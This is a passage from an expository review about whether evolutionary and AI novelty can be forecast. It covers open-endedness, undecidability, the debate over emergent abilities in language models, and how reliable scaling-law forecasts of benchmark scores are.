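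An observer can describe exploratory novelties in advance and estimate how likely they are, even if there are far too many for evolution to try them all. The observer may be able to predict the general type of an expansive novelty, such as another way of crossing the ground, without knowing the design. The observer cannot make a specific forecast of a transformational novelty, because they lack the concept for it, but they can still count how often such novelties appeared in the past and estimate when the next might come.

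People making that last kind of forecast can easily expect too much. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry studied major evolutionary transitions, such as when separate organisms join into a larger one that reproduces as a whole. Packard and colleagues discuss Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's view that the transitions in their survey could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more.

Whether a novelty is transformational depends on what the observer already knows. Banzhaf and colleagues add each new concept to the observer's existing concepts once it has appeared, so they don't count a second major transition as transformational. Taylor keeps comparing the system with the observer's original concepts, because each transformational novelty opens up further possibilities. Banzhaf and colleagues' rule is more useful for forecasting, because an observer who has seen one major transition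 can look out for another.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, make the stronger claim that no law could determine the path evolution takes. Physicists start by describing the set of all states a system could be in, called its phase space. For a gas, this can mean three numbers for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Laws then determine how the system moves through that space. Even if the number of particles changes, physicists know what an extra particle could do. Longo and colleagues argue that evolution is different because the relevant quantities themselves keep changing, in ways nobody can state beforehand.

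Their main example is the swim bladder, which fish use to float at a constant depth. On their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some of these lungs, leaving a sac of water and air that could evolve into an organ for controlling buoyancy. The swim bladder then created a place where a worm or bacterium might evolve to live. Natural selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish float, and the new habitat was a side effect.

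Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could list every human feature that might gain a new use in the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments in which selection might act, or know when the list was complete. They write that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

Even a complete list of possible molecules would not include their uses, which depend on the rest of the organism and its surroundings. Someone could completely describe a lung protein, for example, without ever thinking of buoyancy. Proteins are chains of 20 common kinds of unit, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains of 200 units. These could be listed in principle because their number is finite, although Longo and colleagues calculate that the universe could never make them all.

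This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write a complete list of future functions, but most forecasts don't need one. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without listing every way a fire can start, and can allow for causes nobody has thought of. The curve fitted to the fitness of Lenski's bacteria predicted their later fitness without a list of future mutations. Known physical limits also apply to functions nobody has imagined, so whatever evolves to live in swim bladders will need a source of energy.

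Longo and colleagues acknowledge that evolution isn't entirely random, since octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar camera-like eyes. Their argument is strongest against forecasts of a particular function nobody has yet conceived, and much weaker against forecasts of totals, rates, or abilities that have already evolved elsewhere.

### Questions that no procedure can always answer

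A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every case of it correctly. The best-known example is whether a computer program will ever stop. Suppose a program P could always predict this correctly. Someone could then write another program that runs P on its own code and does the opposite of what P predicts, running forever if P predicts it will stop and stopping if P predicts it will run forever. P would be wrong about this program, so P cannot exist.

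*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in systems that change in separate steps, never settle into a cycle and have infinitely many possible states. If the proof applies to a system, no procedure can answer every question about its distant future.

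Undecidability does not make every case difficult. A program whose only instruction is "stop" will obviously stop. A deadline also makes the question answerable, because one can find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Most useful forecasts have a deadline of some kind. But running a copy of the system may take as long as waiting for the real one, if a copy is possible at all.

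The proof's assumption of infinitely many states matters too. López-Díaz and colleagues studied networks of 100 switches. The basic version has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, which is a finite number but too many to check one by one. They watched each network for a million steps and gave high scores to those that moved between several long-lasting cycles. Networks that settled into one cycle scored close to zero, as did pure noise. They describe the score as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness and warn that it can't establish whether a biological system is open-ended in the full sense.

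Stephen Wolfram has emphasised a related difficulty called computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if an observer can only find out its future by working through every step. A standard example is rule 110, which applies to a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless it and both its neighbours are all black, in which case it becomes white. This simple rule can produce very complicated patterns.

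However, an observer may not need to predict every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld described such systems in less detail and found that irreducible ones can be predictable at this coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) reports that even rule 110 becomes relatively simple at such a level. It also describes the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, though office workers can still predict the temperature. But a coarse forecast, like a forecast of a language model's average loss, helps only if it covers what the observer wants to know.

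### Predicting what people will discover

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly affects history, and that we can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. We therefore can't predict the future course of history as far as it depends on that knowledge. His simplest reason is that if we could predict today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would already know it today. He also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

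The argument is strongest for predictions of a discovery's content. To predict the full proof of a theorem, a mathematician would have to produce the proof. But she may correctly predict that somebody will prove the theorem within ten years without knowing how. People can also foresee what a discovery would make possible before they know how to make the discovery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, several years before the discovery of uranium fission made one practical.

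Popper's argument also matters less when the observer knows more than the system. A teacher can predict that a pupil will discover Pythagoras's theorem because the teacher already knows it. People predicting an AI system's abilities are in the same position while the system is learning to do things humans can already do. They lose this advantage if the system starts discovering things nobody knows.

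Popper did not think his argument ruled out all prediction about society. He accepted that economists, for example, could predict what would happen under stated conditions. Similarly, an observer could predict that cheaper computing will lead people to run more experiments, even if the observer doesn't know what those experiments will find.

### Are AI systems open-ended?

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues judged some AI systems to be open-ended, but only in narrow fields. One was AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and beat people who had studied its earlier ones. But it did not necessarily explore the whole game. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

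Another was AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. It learned to handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks over time, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. An observer who watched AdA for three weeks and assumed it would keep producing surprises at the same rate would have overestimated its later novelty.

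Hughes and colleagues judged that the foundation models of the time, large models trained on broad collections of data, were not open-ended because developers typically trained them on fixed data. An observer who had learned everything in the data would eventually find nothing new in the model, as with the noisy television. But no human could learn that much, and Hughes and colleagues accepted that such a model may appear open-ended to people on a broad enough subject. They also noted that developers periodically retrain models on new data, and that a model can combine ideas from whatever text a user gives it. We can therefore infer little from their argument about what a human observer could predict.

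Since then, researchers have built more systems that combine language models with variation and selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve does this in mathematics. A language model changes some of the better programs in a population, and a separate program, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so much of the direction came from people.

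*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduces a coding agent that changes its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can start a new branch from any of them, but it cannot change the procedure for maintaining the archive and choosing which versions to modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by how well whole groups of related agents improve. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes another successor, in which the method for making improvements can also change.

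*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents and a similar system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended" because of how much of their own machinery they can modify. But a system that is free to change everything may still produce the same few designs. To test whether a system is open-ended in the sense used by Hughes and colleagues, researchers would have to train several predictors, each on the system's output up to a different date, and compare how well they predict later output without further training. This would produce a table like the one for the symbol machine.

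Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran a simpler test. They asked language models to change a small program 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid change so that selection could not affect the result. They then counted the different programs and program structures that appeared. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right", for example, makes a new program with the same structure.

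| How the program was changed | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, without a language model | about 270 | about 143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, lowest result | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, highest result | 301 | 225 |

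The first three rows are averages. In the main experiment, which used 50 versions of the instruction, 87% of runs produced fewer than 20 structures. New programs usually appeared quickly for the first 50 to 100 steps and then became rare. An observer who extrapolated from the first 50 steps would usually have predicted far too much variety. But a few versions kept producing new structures throughout, and versions with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results.

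The test used one small programming language. Gurkan and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 30 times with each of four instructions, but ran each of the other models only once per instruction. They also left out selection and archives, which might keep a complete system exploring for longer. Random changes also produced great variety, so a large number of structures doesn't show that an observer could learn anything from them.

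Complete systems can also keep producing new programs without gaining much ability. *EVIL* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for analysing event sequences and time series, and extended one run from 100 rounds to 800. The search found 21 successive programs that each set a new best score on the data used for selection, the last of them about 400 lines long. But the gains were tiny, and performance on separate test data did not noticeably improve. The test may have been too easy to distinguish the programs, and a five-minute limit on running time may have excluded some better ones. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) likewise found that the novelty of a model's suggestions did not predict the search's final performance. Frequent small improvements were a much better predictor.

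People may also be responsible for some of the novelty. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studied agents on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, and interviewed their users. The users whose agents produced the most novel output placed more value on novelty for its own sake. One wanted to know whether his system could "stably generate even like a little bit of novelty on its own". The interviews can't show whether the users' interest caused the difference. If it did, predicting what those agents would do next would also require predicting what their users would ask for.

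## Do new abilities of language models appear without warning?

By 2022, developers could forecast the average loss of a planned language model quite well, but its abilities often surprised them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

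Ganguli and colleagues also describe a kind of surprise that doesn't depend on the model's size. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, trained GPT-3 further on fantasy role-playing. Players then found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. GPT-3 could do this before the game existed, but someone who had only seen it tell fantasy stories might have thought the ability was new.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. One of their examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion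 did much better.

Wei and colleagues' most instructive example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design or its training on next-word prediction, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. Even the people who knew GPT-3 best had underestimated the effect of scale. But the largest PaLM still failed dozens of other tests, and Wei and colleagues could not predict which of them models would pass next.

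They also warn that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to begin to do three-digit sums. Other researchers trained versions of LaMDA to write out the intermediate steps, which began to help with eight-digit sums at only 40 million parameters.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the tester gives credit only when every step is right, the model's expected score is *p*¹⁰.

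| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

When the success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task, although it had been making fewer wrong steps all along.

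Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. For an answer of *L* tokens (words, pieces of words or digits), they use two approximations:

chance of a perfect answer ≈ *p*^*L*

average number of wrong tokens ≈ *L* × (1 − *p*).

Mistakes are not really independent, but the first formula gives curves much like the published ones. Multiple-choice tests can create a jump even when the answer is a single letter. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, so raising that probability from 24% to 27% can change the score from zero to one.

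Small tests make improvement look even more sudden. A model that gets half its steps right will complete about one in a thousand ten-step tasks, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such tasks. Large gaps in size between models can also make gradual improvement look sudden. The GPT-3 versions that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, with none between the last two.

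"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. Versions of GPT-3 of different sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The improvement became smooth when the same answers were scored by how many tokens had to be added, removed or changed to correct them. Longer tests showed that even the smallest version did better than chance.

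Schaeffer and colleagues next examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified there appeared under two of 39 kinds of score, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because most jumps would appear under those scores anyway if most tests used them. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's results jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

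Finally, the researchers created sudden jumps in networks that process images by changing how they scored them. As one kind of network grew, it reproduced pictures with steadily smaller errors. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. In another experiment, they gave credit only if a network identified every handwritten character in a set, and the ability again seemed to appear suddenly.

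These experiments show that the choice of score can produce a jump and that this explains some well-known examples, but not that it explains all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer sounded more confident when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

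### When a perfect answer is what counts

For some tasks, an all-or-nothing score measures what the user wants, because a partly correct answer is useless. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a computer program with one wrong line may not run at all. If a model goes from 11% to 60% on a task of this kind, its usefulness has jumped, even though its accuracy on each step has not.

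*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes this objection and adds that researchers may find a smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, and so overestimate how predictable it was. Counting wrong digits is an obvious way to give partial credit in addition, but it is much less obvious what to count for an ability that nobody has yet imagined.

Even the right measure may not give a useful forecast. Suppose an observer predicts that the next model will get 90% of steps right, give or take five percentage points. Its score on a ten-step task could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%. On a 100-step task, the same forecast gives a range from almost zero to 0.6%. If the model instead got 99% of steps right, it would score 37% on that task. Predicting the score on a long task therefore requires an extremely accurate forecast of the share of steps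 the model will get right.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell in small models whose scores were still flat. This was a sign of progress, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. They also pointed out that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain jumps on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label.

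Some tasks have a threshold however they are scored. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterexample to the mirage argument. It does show that not all jumps come from scoring, but the problem is artificial, and it's not clear how many practical abilities have a similar minimum. Someone who knew the minimum number of layers could also predict the jump exactly, as Fermi predicted when his reactor would start to run.

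### Abilities that wait for the loss to fall

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how far a model's training has progressed. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model did better on MMLU than the largest GPT-3 because it was trained on more text, which its developers had filtered better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares abilities with loss instead of size.

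Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved copies of the models throughout training so they could compare different models at the same loss. At a given loss, the models did about equally well whatever their size.

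On eight of the sets, including tests of reading and common sense, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is present in models with a lower loss but not in models with a higher loss.

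To check whether scoring was responsible, they measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two exams. This probability can rise by any amount, however small, but it too stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score was already improving before that point, but it improved more noticeably afterward.

The early improvement in the Brier score does not necessarily mean that the models were learning the answers. Suppose a model answers four-option questions by assigning 100% probability to one option at random. It scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it instead assigns 25% to each option, its score improves to 0.75 (lower is better), even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real change in that ability, which weakens Schaeffer's result for LaMDA.

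The loss threshold is better evidence than a chart of model size, but it has limited use for prediction. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to a model trained differently. Du's group also found the threshold by training models past it. Someone whose models had only reached a loss of 2.3 would have seen four flat lines, with nothing to indicate whether they would rise at 2.2, at 1.5 or never. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so only the start of the improvement was abrupt.

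### Identical models with different luck

Training starts with random weights and goes through the text in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two otherwise identical training runs can have different seeds. Large models are expensive to train, so developers usually train only one of each size, and nobody can tell from one run how much of the result was due to luck.

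Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed. They tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually.

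This can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose that models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task, and somebody trains one of each. The results have a 57% chance of showing a clean break, with every model below some size failing and every larger one succeeding. But the break could come in any of four places, each with less than a 20% chance. Somebody who repeated the experiment would probably find a different threshold, or none.

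Zhao and colleagues did find one change that was abrupt across all the seeds. No model with a single layer could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and the first successes appeared at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so someone who had trained only one model of each size would probably have overestimated it.

The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured each model's largest loss on any single token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split. They also found two groups with Qwen2.5, a larger language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer using 80 different seeds, then trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% and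 another scored 25% or more. A version three times as large scored around chance or better with every seed.

Those copies scored zero, which is worse than guessing, because they had not learned to answer with one of the permitted letters. The sudden improvement therefore came largely from learning to follow the exam's format. This could explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found for MMLU, but probably not all of it. One of the tests on which their models improved smoothly had a similar multiple-choice format, and the mathematical word problems were not multiple-choice.

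### Watching an ability arrive

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when individual models learned a task. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. At each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, they studied ten models trained from different random seeds. In one task, the model read a list of numbers, then the same list without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

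Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. The share that succeeded rose with size, and at 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. In each successful run, the probability the model assigned to the right number stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps, so the change took less than 1% of the training.

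The researchers traced the change to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects how the model processes the current one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Before the change, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the list. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous number and another to the place in the first list from which the model had to copy.

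Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns caused the ability by taking the last saved copy that failed and giving 16 of its attention heads the patterns from the first copy that succeeded. With no other change, the earlier copy recovered most of the later one's performance. The rest of the model had been nearly ready, and learning the right patterns was the step that held it back. Similarly, earlier mutations in the citrate-eating bacteria had prepared them for the mutation that let them eat citrate.

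This is good evidence of an abrupt change inside a model, with two reservations. First, a chart of probabilities can hide early progress, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is hardly visible, even though it halves the loss on that token. The researchers partly answer this with artificial tasks, in which the loss itself stayed level and then dropped sharply. Second, when they steered the attention heads towards the right pattern from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once.

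The other reservation is that each chart follows a single example. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples of a task at different times. Its average score on a long test could therefore rise fairly smoothly even if it learned each example abruptly. They cite Michaud and colleagues, who suggested that a model's overall loss falls smoothly because it combines the effects of many small skills, each learned abruptly.

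An observer may have less to predict if there are fewer skills than tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses an argument by Lu and colleagues that the supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt. This could explain why so many abilities seemed to appear at similar model sizes. But the observer would still have to predict in-context learning, which other researchers have found also develops within a short stretch of training.

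The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of one of the largest models to see whether its more sophisticated abilities appear in the same way.

### Progress that a test does not register

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks learning tables of calculations, such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks trained on only part of each table. They soon got that part right but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, some quickly became almost perfect on the rest too.

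An observer who checked only the final answers would have seen no progress for a long time. The training loss was already close to zero and the test score was flat, so stopping the training would have seemed sensible.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added numbers. It first memorised the training examples, then gradually developed a general method that treated numbers as rotations, like the positions of a clock's hand, and combined them using trigonometry. The researchers measured how much of the network's performance came from this method, and found that this amount rose well before the test score did. The score improved sharply only as the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

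So there was a precursor, although nobody could have seen it in the test results. Nanda and colleagues also needed a finished network to learn what to look for, and someone watching an ability develop for the first time would not have one. The next network of the same kind would be much less surprising.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Grokking begins after a network has fitted its training examples, whereas a language model usually still has plenty to learn from its text during its long first stage of training. Du and colleagues suggest that such a model could have completely fitted some patterns, such as those in addition, while still doing badly on the text as a whole.

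### Abrupt or merely unforeseen?

An ability can appear "without warning" because the score rises abruptly, because something inside the model changes abruptly, or because nobody predicted it. Abrupt rises in score are often reported but easy to misread, since the choice of scoring method, a short test or an unlucky random seed can produce one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of AI models, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

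The best evidence for abrupt changes of mechanism comes from small models learning simple tasks. Even in these models, the changes occur at different times in different training runs, and the chance that a model will learn a task usually rises gradually with its size. This is a reason to doubt that an ability becomes available at one particular size, except where a model has too few layers to perform the task at all.

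The evidence most clearly supports the third meaning. GPT-3's developers did not foresee that a larger model of much the same design would pass the Word in Context test, and this would be true whether scores jumped or rose smoothly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one score and rises smoothly under another. For someone trying to predict the ability, the answer depends on whether anyone could have known about the smooth score and extrapolated it accurately before the ability appeared.

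An unforeseen ability may still have been foreseeable. In 2022, most observers had one run of each model, a few widely spaced sizes and a score that gave no partial credit. Each of these limits hid information that later researchers recovered by counting wrong digits, training more seeds or looking at attention patterns. They did so for abilities they already knew about, which is easier than predicting one that no model has yet shown.

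## Can an ability be forecast before a model has it?

Researchers can explain a jump in ability after it happens, but to forecast one they must commit to a prediction beforehand. They have tried four kinds of early evidence: smaller models' scores, a model's scores on other tests, the effect of extra training on a particular task, and changes inside the network.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

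OpenAI made the best-known forecast from smaller models while training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code shortly after training began. The prediction was very accurate, and it came from a scaling law fitted to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

OpenAI also tried to predict an ability, writing short programs in Python. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The pass rate *q* is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaged over problems, OpenAI found that approximately

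average of −ln(*q*) = *A* / *C*^*k*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and *k* are constants fitted to smaller models. Take *k* = 0.3, purely for illustration, and suppose all the problems are equally hard. Ten times the computing power then halves −ln(*q*), so a pass rate of 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, then 56%. A model that nearly always fails can therefore lie on the same curve as one that usually succeeds.

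The company registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were mostly close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI included only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. The forecast therefore covered programming problems that small models could already solve occasionally, and left out the hardest ones.

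Another task defied its trend. Hindsight Neglect comes from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it works. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. It first sees several examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. Then it gets a bet where the two don't match. For instance, a player had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and won. The expected value was

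0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $100 = −$89.50,

so this was a bad bet despite the win. A model that has picked up the simpler rule "winning bets are good" will get it wrong. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. An observer who extrapolated from the smaller models would have expected too little.

### How often do such extrapolations work?

GPT-4 was one model from one developer. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined a broader set of results, which Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tests. Only 18 of the tests (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as the models' loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend, or improved suddenly in a way that would have been hard to extrapolate.

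Small differences between experiments could change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, did not move steadily in one direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices, and the models also differed. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the other group's results showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore applies to a particular set of models and tests, and a different set could give a much higher or lower figure.

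Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by controlling more of the conditions. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, on a fixed mixture of text and with a fixed number of tokens per parameter. They predicted scores on 12 tests with a formula much like OpenAI's, after adjusting multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any in the fit, the average error was about two percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

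These forecasts are good, but they predict only how an ability will improve after it has appeared, not when it will appear. Krajewski's group left out any model that scored less than five points above guessing, because such low scores vary too much. A more flexible curve with a bend in it was more accurate on six of the 12 tests and less accurate on the other six, and nobody would have known beforehand which curve to trust for each test.

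Poorly run small experiments may explain some of the failures. Developers choose settings such as the step size before training begins, and small models are very sensitive to them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tried four combinations at each size would have about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The smaller model would often look worse than it should, which would distort any curve drawn through the results.

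Lourie's group could not see a scaling law with four combinations per size, but with 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. The researchers advise against relying on the extrapolated numbers alone, because small errors compound. Their law also predicts loss rather than any particular ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews other attempts to improve such forecasts, including more complicated curves, and calls reliable prediction of task scores an unsolved challenge.

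### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many popular tests are multiple-choice, and their scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each step of the scoring. The tester keeps only the model's probabilities for the listed options, and marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability.

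Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the wrong options get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 60%. Predicting the 40% exactly is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

The same thing can make a score move backwards while a model improves. These numbers are invented to show how:

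| Model | Right option | Most likely wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 4% | Right |
| Medium | 10% | 12% | Wrong |
| Large | 40% | 20% | Right |

The probability of the right option rises at every step, but the answer changes from right to wrong and back again. Schaeffer's group found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models use more computing power. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

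The researchers measured how much the relationship between computing power and performance weakened in five families of models. On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the probability a model gave the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers counted only the probabilities of the listed options, this was true of only 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

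These errors don't necessarily cancel out over a long test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so increases and decreases in a wrong option's probability can have unequal effects. To forecast the score well, an observer would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer's group thinks this might be possible, but hasn't shown that it is.

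### Comparing many public models

Most observers can't afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 published models from 21 families. Computing power alone is a poor way to compare models from different developers, because some developers get more out of it than others, so the paper compares the models by their scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

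The scores mostly rose and fell together. One number, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. With one number instead of three, the method works like this:

general capability = *a* + *b* × log(*C*)

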